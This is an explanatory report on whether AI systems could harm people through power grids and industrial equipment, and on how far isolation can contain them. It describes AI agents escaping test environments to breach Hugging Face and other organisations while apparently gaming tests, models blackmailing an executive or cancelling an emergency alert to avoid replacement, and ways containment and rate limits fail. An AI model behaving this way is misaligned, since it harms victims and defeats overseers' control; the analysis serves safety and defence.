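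In May 2026, NERC issued an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), after finding that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres and similar loads. It listed seven actions, such as collecting better data on how each site reacts to a dip, testing new sites before they open and installing fault recorders. The companies had to report back, but NERC could not penalise them for failing to act. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) set December as the target for its board to adopt a new, binding standard. Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026) reports that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to the federal energy regulator in November.

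### Why synchronised chips are a special problem

AI training can also make a data centre's load swing up and down continuously. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA explain why in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025). In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips each process their share of the data at nearly full power. They then stop to exchange results, and their power can drop almost to idle. No chip can start the next round until all have finished, so their power use rises and falls together. The total can swing by tens or even hundreds of megawatts, mostly between 0.2 and 3 times a second.

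By the formula above, these swings barely change the frequency of a large grid. A load that rises and falls by 100 MW once a second would move the 100 GW grid in the example by only about 0.001 Hz either way. The danger is resonance, because long power lines and the generators at their ends naturally oscillate at certain frequencies. Small changes in load that match one of those frequencies can build up into a large oscillation, as well-timed pushes do on a playground swing.

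Choukse and colleagues cite an incident in January 2019, when a faulty power station in Florida caused a power oscillation with swings of about 200 MW. The oscillation stopped only when operators took the unit off the grid. It did no serious harm, but the researchers point out that a large training run could cause a stronger one.

They also warn that resonance could crack a turbine's shaft. This seems less likely than an oscillation between parts of the grid. Most of the energy in the swings they measured lies below 3 Hz. By their figures, long lines resonate below 1 Hz and neighbouring generators at about 1–2.5 Hz, but shafts only start to resonate at about 7 Hz. The rhythm of a training run depends on the model and the software, though, so future runs could come closer to a shaft's frequency.

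The engineers tested several remedies. One program, called Firefly, gives idle chips pointless calculations to keep their power use up, which wastes energy and slows training by less than 5%. Some of NVIDIA's newer chips have built-in limits on how fast their power use can change and how low it can fall. Batteries in the racks can also absorb the swings.

An AI might be able to make these swings worse on purpose, but it would need to control a substantial part of a data centre's computers and the software or firmware that smooths their load. A grid operator that noticed the oscillation could disconnect the site, as happened with the unit in Florida. No one has reported a deliberate attack of this kind.

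### Are grids fragile?

People who think grids are fragile can point to their dependence on a few pieces of equipment. Large transformers are often built to order, and a replacement can take two years or more. In 2014, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on a federal analysis that found that losing nine key substations on a hot day could black out most of the United States. Many sites also share the same equipment and weaknesses. In Poland, default passwords helped one group damage devices at 30 sites in a day.

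The same attack also shows how differences between sites hinder an attacker. Where someone had changed the password on an operator's computer, the attackers could not get in and the computer survived. At the smaller heating plant, they failed to connect to some of the motor drives, probably because they had not studied them well enough. An attack on hundreds of sites would run into many more such differences, although these would be less of an obstacle to an AI that could adapt to each one than to a fixed script.

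Grids can also lose a lot of equipment and keep working. In 2013, gunmen in California damaged 17 large transformers at a substation near San Jose. Operators avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, and repairs took about a month. In Ukraine, crews restored power by hand within hours. Manual restoration is harder where there are many unmanned sites far apart, or where a company no longer has enough staff who can work without computers.

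Russia probably has more experience of hacking grids than any other country, yet since 2022 it has done most of its damage to Ukraine's power supply with missiles and drones. That may partly be because those weapons were available in a war, but it suggests that destroying transformers through software is difficult even for a state with years of practice.

Grid collapse and lasting equipment damage are therefore separate risks. The Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed within seconds without any attacker, so a wide blackout is possible, and software could in principle cause one. But most customers had power again by the next morning, because the protection systems that disconnected the generators also prevented damage to them. To leave a country without power for weeks, an attacker would have to destroy equipment at many sites before those systems acted, and no cyberattack has come close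 to doing so.

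## What could today's AI systems do unaided?

People planned and directed the attacks on power grids and factories. An AI acting without human direction would have to find a target, break in, learn how the equipment works and make it do something dangerous, or get people to do the physical work. In tests during 2026, the best models did much of the computer work alone. No AI agent has been publicly confirmed to have used those skills to injure someone.

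### The argument that an AI needs no body

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI far more intelligent than people would probably wipe them out. The book's online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, says that even without a body, an AI with internet access could do anything that a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. It could get people to help by asking, paying, tricking or blackmailing them, much as crime bosses have run their organisations from prison. It could also take over robots, or it might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

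The supplement's real-life examples are much milder. Language models planned a storytelling event and invited people to it. Text written by a language model led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2025, so many users objected that the company soon brought it back. These cases show that an AI's output can get people to act, but going to a parade takes little effort. The persuasion experiments don't show much more, since their participants gave away only pennies. Nobody has measured how often an AI could get a stranger to hurt someone.

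The weaknesses of current models limit what an AI could do now, but they don't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who are mainly concerned with a future superintelligence.

An AI system can do "anything a remote worker can do" only if it has an account, some money and a way to send messages, and many have none of these. This limit is weakening as companies give agents email and payment tools and let them run code for hours. An agent that can break into other systems may also gain access that nobody gave it.

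Long plans also give an agent many chances to fail. If a plan has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole plan only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. So a model that fails at most long tasks may need only a small improvement in reliability to become good at them. These figures apply when a single mistake ruins the plan, but a capable agent often notices a mistake and tries something else. An agent attempting physical harm may have less room to recover, because a failed attempt can trip a safety system or alert the staff.

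The third weakness is that the largest models run on expensive chips in data centres, where people can switch them off. To avoid this, a model would have to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on simplified versions of some of the tasks involved. Success rates rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

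The hardware objection is weaker for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. In 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in AISI's internal tests. The gap has since narrowed, but that comparison does not show whether open-weight models will match the most recent jump in hacking ability. Being able to switch a model off also helps only if someone notices the need in time.

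### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attacker starts with a foothold inside it and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model then failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came before the industrial part, so the failure gave little evidence of how well it could attack machinery. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported soon afterwards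 that a newer version of the same model had completed both ranges.

| Model | Company network (32 steps) | Industrial range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never finished; 16 steps on average | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | No success reported |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

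With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would do this much better by chance roughly one time in five. Its success on the industrial range is stronger evidence of progress, because no model had solved that range before.

Results on shorter tasks support the same conclusion. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by how long it takes a human expert. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt, so the tests were too easy to measure the limit of its ability.

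The simulations are easier to attack than most real targets because they have no security staff looking for the intruder, they lack much of the usual protective software, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. The models also start inside the network with instructions to attack. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but cannot say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

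*The Offensive Frontier*, a study by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, had 18 American and Chinese models attack a more realistic company network without human help. It scored them by the network's own logs, which was sensible because models often overstate what they have done. The best model could complete an entire attack. But ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* says that defences designed against AI attackers cut their success by more than 95%. Booz Allen sells defences against AI, so it has an interest in both findings, and other researchers should check them. If the finding about defences holds up, AISI's results may greatly overstate the danger to networks that have them, though many networks don't.

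### Attacks on industrial equipment

Booz Allen also built a mock factory in a laboratory in Virginia, with real industrial controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that AI models achieved all eight objectives they were given. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the part that controls the machinery. In another test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it. The models had no engineering documents and no guidance on industrial equipment.

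Human operators approved every action that could have a physical effect, as Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out, so the models were not entirely unaided. The company also chose the objectives. It did not name the models, and no independent team has repeated the work. Some protections held, at least briefly. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely. The test still weakens the claim that AI is useful only against office computers. The models mostly did what a skilled engineer could have done, but in minutes or hours instead of days.

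Another test, by the security company Frenos, measured how well AI models plan attacks on infrastructure. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, Frenos gave ten models information about simulated water and power systems. The three best commercial models produced a workable plan 89.5% to 92.9% of the time, while the best open-weight model managed 36.2%. Only 576 of the study's 16,980 tests were simulated runs, and most of the rest were single decisions. The plans sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker lacked. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, presents the findings as a sign that infrastructure operators are running out of time. That may be true, but a study of written plans is weak evidence for it.

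Moving an arm is also easier than breaking an industrial plant. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky studied attackers who had reached industrial machinery and found that they differed in whether they understood the equipment well enough to damage it, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). Many could send a command to a controller without knowing what would happen next. Models have been trained on a great many equipment manuals, so the need for this knowledge may protect plants less well against AI than against an ordinary criminal, though manuals don't cover the quirks of a particular plant.

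Attackers are already using AI against such targets. Intruders who broke into several Mexican government organisations relied mostly on Claude to explore the networks, and it identified a water utility's management system as a possible way to reach the equipment. The security company Dragos found no evidence that they reached it. Help Net Security reports that attacks on water utilities in at least seven US states over about six months caused flooding and loss of pressure. It also reports an attack that stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. No one has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI.

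### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's safety framework. No earlier OpenAI model had done so, and the company's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was rated "High", one level lower. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the "Critical" rating means that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

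OpenAI explained in August that a model qualifies for the framework's rating if it can either produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Neither requires the model to damage a machine or hurt anyone, so it could qualify by breaking into bank servers.

OpenAI gave its own product the rating, but an outside security company, Irregular, also found a large improvement. Working with OpenAI, Irregular gave the models 226 hacking challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

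Astra's users do not get all of this ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions before release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) says these protections can pause or stop a task, sometimes a legitimate one. They matter less for an agent inside the developer's laboratory, where researchers may test a model with some of them switched off.

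### Agents that reached real systems

The most serious known case began in such a test in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws when a group of agents got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from an internal research model with reduced safeguards, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

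The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. They exposed some private data and login details for the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI said that customer data was unaffected, but Hugging Face's account differs slightly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face found no effect on its other public models, datasets or software packages.

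Hugging Face's investigators think the agents were looking for the answers to the test, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how it was scored. Neither explanation involves any intent to hurt people.

Being able to switch off the hardware helps only if people notice the problem in time. Investigators traced about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or two or three a minute on average. OpenAI noticed unusual activity only on 19 July, days after the intrusion had ended. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers throughout, so the company could have stopped them at any moment if it had known about the intrusion.

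Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during security tests (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) adds that malicious software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic blamed faults in the test environments, but security specialists quoted in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) saw a wider problem in how organisations control what agents may do. Both explanations could be right, because a badly configured test lets an agent reach the internet, but the agent still has to attack something there to cause a breach.

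Australia opened a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent read non-public files on an internal government server and wrote files to it, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). An agent that can write to a server can in principle corrupt records that people rely on, though there is no report that this one did.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and what it calls a pattern of similar failures. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported 27. No court has tested these claims, and IBTimes UK notes that the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. The state also says an agent got out of its test environment on 20 September. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but allegedly nobody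 stopped the training run for another two hours.

None of the published accounts of these incidents mentions an injury or damaged machinery. The agents took data, credentials and computing time, and made a lot of work for the victims.

People now tend to suspect AI when large systems fail. In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation regulator all had disruptions, and the Homeland Security Secretary repeated a contact's theory that a superintelligence might be responsible. But IBTimes UK reports that the regulator's problem was linked to the installation of a router, JPMorgan's to a software bug and Microsoft's to a lack of network capacity.

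Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents like those at Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nothing on that scale had happened by December. His forecast is about computers and money, but hospitals and heating systems depend on the internet, so such an attack could well kill people too. It would do so mostly by delaying care and cutting off services, as ransomware attacks may have done.

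### The emergency-alert experiment

Unlike the agents in these incidents, models in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) faced a choice about someone's life, in a fictional setting. The study tested 16 models from several companies.

Each model played an agent that managed a company's email. It learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and end the work it had been told to pursue. The executive then became trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen and a dangerous temperature. An automatic alert was about to call the emergency services, and the model could cancel it. The model had been told that it should cancel only false alarms, and that cancelling an alert in a real emergency would lead to deaths.

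Most of the models cancelled the alert in at least some runs. In a milder scenario from the same study, the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

Critics object that the scenario was contrived, and Lynch and colleagues agree that it was extremely contrived. A real company would be foolish to let an email agent cancel emergency alerts. The scenario also left the model few options and gave it every useful fact, as a thriller does. A model that has learned to continue stories might have cancelled the alert because the plot seemed to lead there.

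The blackmail scenario provided some evidence on this point. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was being tested. If the model had merely been playing along with an obvious fiction, one would expect more blackmail when it said it was being tested. But this evidence relies on the model's own statements about what it believed, which may not be accurate. The experiment gives good reason not to put an agent in charge of an emergency alert, though the percentages cannot be used to estimate how often a deployed agent would let someone die.

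At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use. The Hugging Face attack has since shown that agents will break into a stranger's systems outside a fictional scenario, so such experiments are harder to dismiss as storytelling. But the attack did not involve a decision to let a person come to harm.

The alert scenario also shows how an agent could kill someone without supplying any energy. The lack of oxygen would have killed the executive, and the model only had to stop help from coming. That requires much less skill than making a machine hit someone, but it also requires a person who is already in danger and a safeguard the agent has permission to switch off.

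### From a computer network to a chosen injury

Suppose an agent has taken over every computer in a factory and is trying to injure one worker. It has to find out which machine she works at, when she is within the machine's reach, how the machine moves, and how it responds to unusual commands. The agent can't override a physical interlock from the network. It may get only one attempt, since a machine that lurches unexpectedly will make people step back and call an engineer. None of the tests described here measured any of this.

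Harming people at random would be easier, because an agent that shut down the heating in a cold city would not need to know who lived there. Injuring a chosen person might also be easier if they already have a device attached, such as an insulin pump, or if the agent can persuade someone else to act. The size of the gap therefore depends on the victim and the equipment, and a single figure for "AI hacking ability" is a poor measure of it.

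The clearest laboratory evidence that the gap is closing would be a model succeeding in a version of the Booz Allen test with security staff defending the network, a working safety instrumented system and no human approvals. The researchers could put a crash-test dummy in the danger zone, specify the injury in advance and see whether the model could cause it on equipment it had never encountered. Repeated success, confirmed by a second team, would be alarming. AISI is already adding active defences to its ranges, which covers part of this setup.

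Outside the laboratory, three signs would matter most. One would be an investigation that traced damaged machinery to an agent nobody had told to attack it. Another would be a documented case of an agent hiring or persuading someone, on its own initiative, to hurt another person, because the agent would not need to control any machinery. The third would be an agent that kept running on computers its developer did not control after the developer had tried to shut it down. Investigators could find any of these only if the logs survived, and the logs at the smaller Polish heating plant did not.

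## How far can isolation contain an AI?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be working in isolation, which limits what a computer can exchange with the rest of the world. To protect people, a laboratory can isolate an AI, or the owner of a power station can isolate the machinery from every AI and hacker outside. Isolating the machinery is usually much easier, because a turbine needs far less contact with the world than a chatbot does.

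### From a software sandbox to a shielded room

A sandbox is software that controls a program's access to the rest of the computer. When the program tries to open a file or a network connection, the sandbox blocks anything its rules don't allow. Many sandboxes use a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer, so a program can delete everything it finds without affecting the real one. Sandboxes stop accidents and most ordinary malware, but they may have flaws, and the models that most need containing are also the best at finding them. A sandbox also fails if someone leaves a connection open by mistake, as happened in some of the tests in 2026.

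A filtered network adds a barrier outside the computer. A firewall lets through only the traffic its rules permit, such as a connection to one approved website. An AI that gets out of its sandbox still can't contact most other machines. But it can contact the approved ones, and if one of them forwards messages, the AI can use it to reach others.

Industrial plants divide their networks into segments. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute, recommends keeping the plant's network separate from the office network, which usually has email and internet access. Many engineers use the Purdue model, which puts sensors and actuators at Level 0, controllers at Level 1, operators' screens at Level 2, systems for the whole site at Level 3 and business computers above that. NIST advises using firewalls to let only neighbouring levels communicate,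 so an office computer at Level 4 can't send a command straight to a controller. An intruder has to take over a machine at each level in turn, and staff have a chance to notice every step. Traffic on a plant's network is also repetitive, which makes an odd command easier to spot.

Segmentation slows attackers down but does not always stop them, as the AI models in Booz Allen's mock factory showed. Many sensors and actuators also cannot check who sent a message, so an intruder at the bottom level may meet little resistance.

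A one-way gateway, also called a data diode, uses hardware instead of rules to keep data flowing in one direction. In a typical design, the sending side has a light source, the receiving side has a detector, and an optical fibre joins them. The receiving side has nothing that could send light back, so no program on either computer can reverse the flow. A power station can use one to send its readings to head office, and someone who hacks head office can't send commands back through it. NIST gives the example of a gateway between Levels 2 and 3, which may protect the controllers and machinery from an attack on the levels above. However, engineers can't use that link to adjust or repair the plant remotely.

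A gateway that only lets data out protects a plant from an AI elsewhere, but around an AI's own computers it would let the AI send out anything. A gateway that only lets data in would confine the AI, but nobody outside would receive its answers.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless. A remote attacker, however capable, can't send a command across it. But staff still carry data across on discs or memory sticks to update software and retrieve results. Stuxnet probably got into Natanz this way.

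A shielded room has metal walls and filters on its power supply. A radio wave that hits the metal drives currents in it, and these largely cancel the wave on the other side. A shield rated at 100 decibels lets through one ten-billionth of the power. Computers give off faint unintended signals as they run, and shielding makes it much harder for someone outside to read secrets from them. It also cuts off a phone or hidden transmitter brought inside. These measures protect information. People don't need a shielded room to protect their brains from a computer, because its field is far too weak to affect them.

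### Security levels for AI models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them and has enough computing power can run the model without its developer's restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels, drawing on interviews with about 30 experts. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

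| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of isolation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Passwords, access controls and standard network protection |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers; guests on a separate network |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights through software that makes copying difficult |
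| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Separate computers, with a hardware limit on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, or sealed hardware that cannot output the weights |

At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software alone at the most critical points. Engineers remove or disable cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi, and a one-way gateway sends activity logs to a separate network so that nobody can alter them. The gateway would also make it harder for an AI agent to hide what it had done.

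RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a more detailed standard for that level. It comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though this does not mean their companies endorse it. The task force assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

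The draft's main network has no connection to outside networks, but it may link several buildings through encrypted lines. The computers that handle the weights are in "weight enclaves" inside this network. Each enclave stays within one site, runs only approved code and has a hardware limit on outgoing data. AI models' experiments run elsewhere in the main network, in confined environments. The enclave computers that process the most sensitive models are in shielded cabinets, but Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how strong the shielding needs to be.

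The levels mainly concern people who want to steal a model. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with its developer's) as an insider threat. They think many of the same defences would work against it, but their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for it.

Companies have published less about what they do in practice. In May 2025 Anthropic said that two people had to authorise access to its model weights, that it restricted which programs could run on staff computers, and that it had introduced preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. It aimed these measures at attackers who do not work for a state. That month it also excluded all sophisticated insiders from the scope of its security standard. Previously, it had excluded only the most sophisticated ones working for a state. A capable AI agent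 with access to a company's internal systems poses a similar problem to these human insiders.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Measures against losing control of an AI were among the least developed, and companies mostly described research they might do. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's actual security may be better or worse.

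### What a narrow link can stop

The weights of a large model take up a lot of space, which helps the defender because they take time to send. One terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, the speed of a good office connection, and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The slower speed gives security staff much longer to notice the transfer.

RAND suggests a much stricter limit for SL4, under which the data leaving each year might equal 5% of the size of the weights. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13,000 bits per second on average. At that rate, transferring the whole model out would take 20 years.

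But a thief may not need the whole model. Developers can store each weight with fewer digits, often without much loss of quality, and RAND warns that even a quarter of a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. If the original uses 16 bits per weight and the thief copies a quarter of the weights at 4 bits each, the copy takes up 62.5 gigabytes instead of a terabyte. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the weights are at most a tenth of their real size when setting a limit.

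| Speed of the link | All of the weights (1 terabyte) | A quarter of them at 4 bits each (62.5 gigabytes) | A command of 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | Under a millionth of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 6 days | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 50 gigabytes a year | 20 years | 15 months | 0.06 seconds |

The last column shows why a rate limit protects far better against theft of the model than against actions the AI takes over the link. A link too slow for copying the model can still carry an instruction to open a circuit breaker almost instantly. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a persuasive message of 300 words would take only about a second to send.

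RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of the know-how behind better AI systems can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

Limiting how much data can leave a developer's computers still matters for physical safety, because a model that can't copy itself elsewhere has to keep running on computers its developer can switch off. But the experts whom RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both sides could be right about different models, because, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, the method works only if a model is much larger than the useful data it has to send out. If small models become dangerous, or researchers need very large outputs, a limit loose enough for normal work would also let a model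 escape.

### How isolation fails

Air gaps usually fail because someone has to move data across them. At SL5, RAND would make such transfers rare and require several people to approve each one. The data would travel on encrypted media, perhaps optical discs, that hold at most a hundredth of the weights. No more than 50 gigabytes could leave in a month by any route. At that rate, copying out a complete 1-terabyte model would take 20 months, but the 62.5-gigabyte copy described above would take less than six weeks, so the people who approve transfers matter at least as much as the limit.

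Incoming data can also contain hidden attacks on the AI, such as text written to make a model misbehave. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to hold all outside data in a separate area until software and people have checked it for such attacks. They admit that no existing method reliably detects attacks by skilled attackers.

Maintenance links are a common weak point in industry. Many older plants began with no outside connections and gained them later, to save money or to let staff and suppliers work remotely. NIST warns that companies sometimes guard remote sites less well, perhaps with only a padlock and little surveillance, even though someone who breaks in there may reach the main network. The intruders who stopped the smaller Polish heating plant got in through a mobile data network the plant shared with a wind farm.

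Misconfiguration is harder to guard against because the people responsible believe the barrier works. RAND proposes that a company at SL4 test the barrier with software, installed next to the weights, that keeps trying to copy itself out and contact a computer on the internet. If the software succeeded, the company would know the isolation had a hole. This test finds only the routes its designers thought of, and a capable AI might think of others.

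RAND would also limit who can work with the system. At SL3, no more than 50 people could work directly with the weights in an isolated network, and no more than 20 could make copies of them. Some of the experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. At SL5, nobody would be alone with the system, and armed guards would protect it.

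RAND also asks for several independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 has two, SL4 has four and SL5 has eight. If each layer had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, four would fail together once in 10,000 attempts and eight once in 100 million. But this calculation is valid only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all eight, or all eight use the same faulty component, the extra layers add very little protection.

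### Could an AI talk its way out?

Long before chatbots could argue well, researchers asked whether it would be safe to talk to an AI in a "box", a computer whose only connection to the world is a text screen. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this with a role-play in which he played the AI and a volunteer played a gatekeeper who could let it out. They typed messages to each other for at least two hours. Yudkowsky could not offer any reward outside the game, and the gatekeeper could refuse without giving a reason. The first two gatekeepers were sure beforehand that they would refuse, but both let him out. He later played three more games against people who offered him larger sums if he could persuade them. He won one and lost two. He has kept the conversations secret.

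At least three people who expected to refuse changed their minds during the games, so relying on a person to say no is a poor safety plan. Five games are too few to establish how often this would happen. Three successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and that range assumes the volunteers were typical, which is doubtful. The gatekeepers also knew they were not releasing anything, and without the transcripts, nobody can tell whether Yudkowsky's arguments would have worked outside a game. Because he is human, his results are weak evidence of how persuasive an AI would be.

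The persuasion experiments of 2026 are better evidence on that point, although none of the participants was guarding anything.

Making sure that no single person can let the AI out is a better response to the role-plays than choosing stubborn gatekeepers. Under dual authorisation, the AI would have to persuade two people. Delay also helps, because it gives others time to see a change and object. At SL4, RAND suggests waiting at least 24 hours before anyone can approve a change to the code that controls access to the weights. Hardware that cannot output the weights goes further, because persuading its operators would not be enough to extract the weights.

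In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a more useful kind of boxed AI, an "oracle" that only answers questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, because people would act on its answers. For example, if it designed a medicine that no expert fully understood, doctors would have to trust it or give up the benefit. A chatbot without tools is close to an oracle, and Adam Hourican went out into the street with a hammer because of what a chatbot had told him.

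In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy considered using a box for a different purpose, to test a powerful AI before its release. The test may be dangerous because the AI might tamper with the test environment, copy itself to the internet or persuade the staff to do something harmful. A good container therefore has to keep the AI in and keep the results trustworthy, even if the developers don't know the AI's abilities or goals. The attack on Hugging Face fits this warning quite well, because it began with agents trying to game a test.

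### Is there a proof that containment is impossible?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it would harm people.

The proof builds on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. Some programs eventually stop and others run forever, and Turing showed that no general method can always tell which a given program will do. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the method on its own code and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. If the method predicts that the program will stop, the program runs forever, and vice versa. The prediction is wrong either way, so the method can't exist.

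Alfonseca and colleagues connect this to harm in three steps.

1. Suppose a perfect harm checker exists.
2. Take any harmless program, P, and write a new program that first runs P and then, if P stops, does something harmful.
3. Ask the checker about the new program. It does harm if P stops and no harm if P runs forever, so the checker's answer also reveals whether P stops.

Turing showed that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so no method can tell, for every program, whether it will cause harm. The mathematics is sound and seems to apply to an AI intelligent enough to run any program.

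The usual reply is that a builder only needs to restrict one system, not judge every program. It is easy to prove, for example, that a program that only adds two numbers will stop. A builder can also use a checker that rejects anything it can't prove safe. Turing's result does not rule out such a checker, which would reject many harmless programs but never approve a harmful one.

The reply is correct but less reassuring than it may seem. A checker that rejected everything it couldn't prove safe would reject every current large language model, because nobody knows how to prove that one is harmless. A model consists of billions of learned numbers, and whether its output harms anyone depends on the person who reads it and the equipment that acts on it.

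Some people also object that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. A checker could in principle go through every possible state of a real computer. But a memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so this would never work in practice.

The title's more important weakness is that isolation doesn't depend on predicting what a program will do. A one-way gateway blocks harmless and deadly messages alike. The second step of the proof also assumes that the new program has some way of doing harm. On an isolated computer that controls no machinery and sends no messages, the harmful part may have nothing to act on. So although the theorem rules out a perfect checker for harmful programs, it doesn't rule out containing an AI through strict enough isolation.

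### The cost of a useful answer

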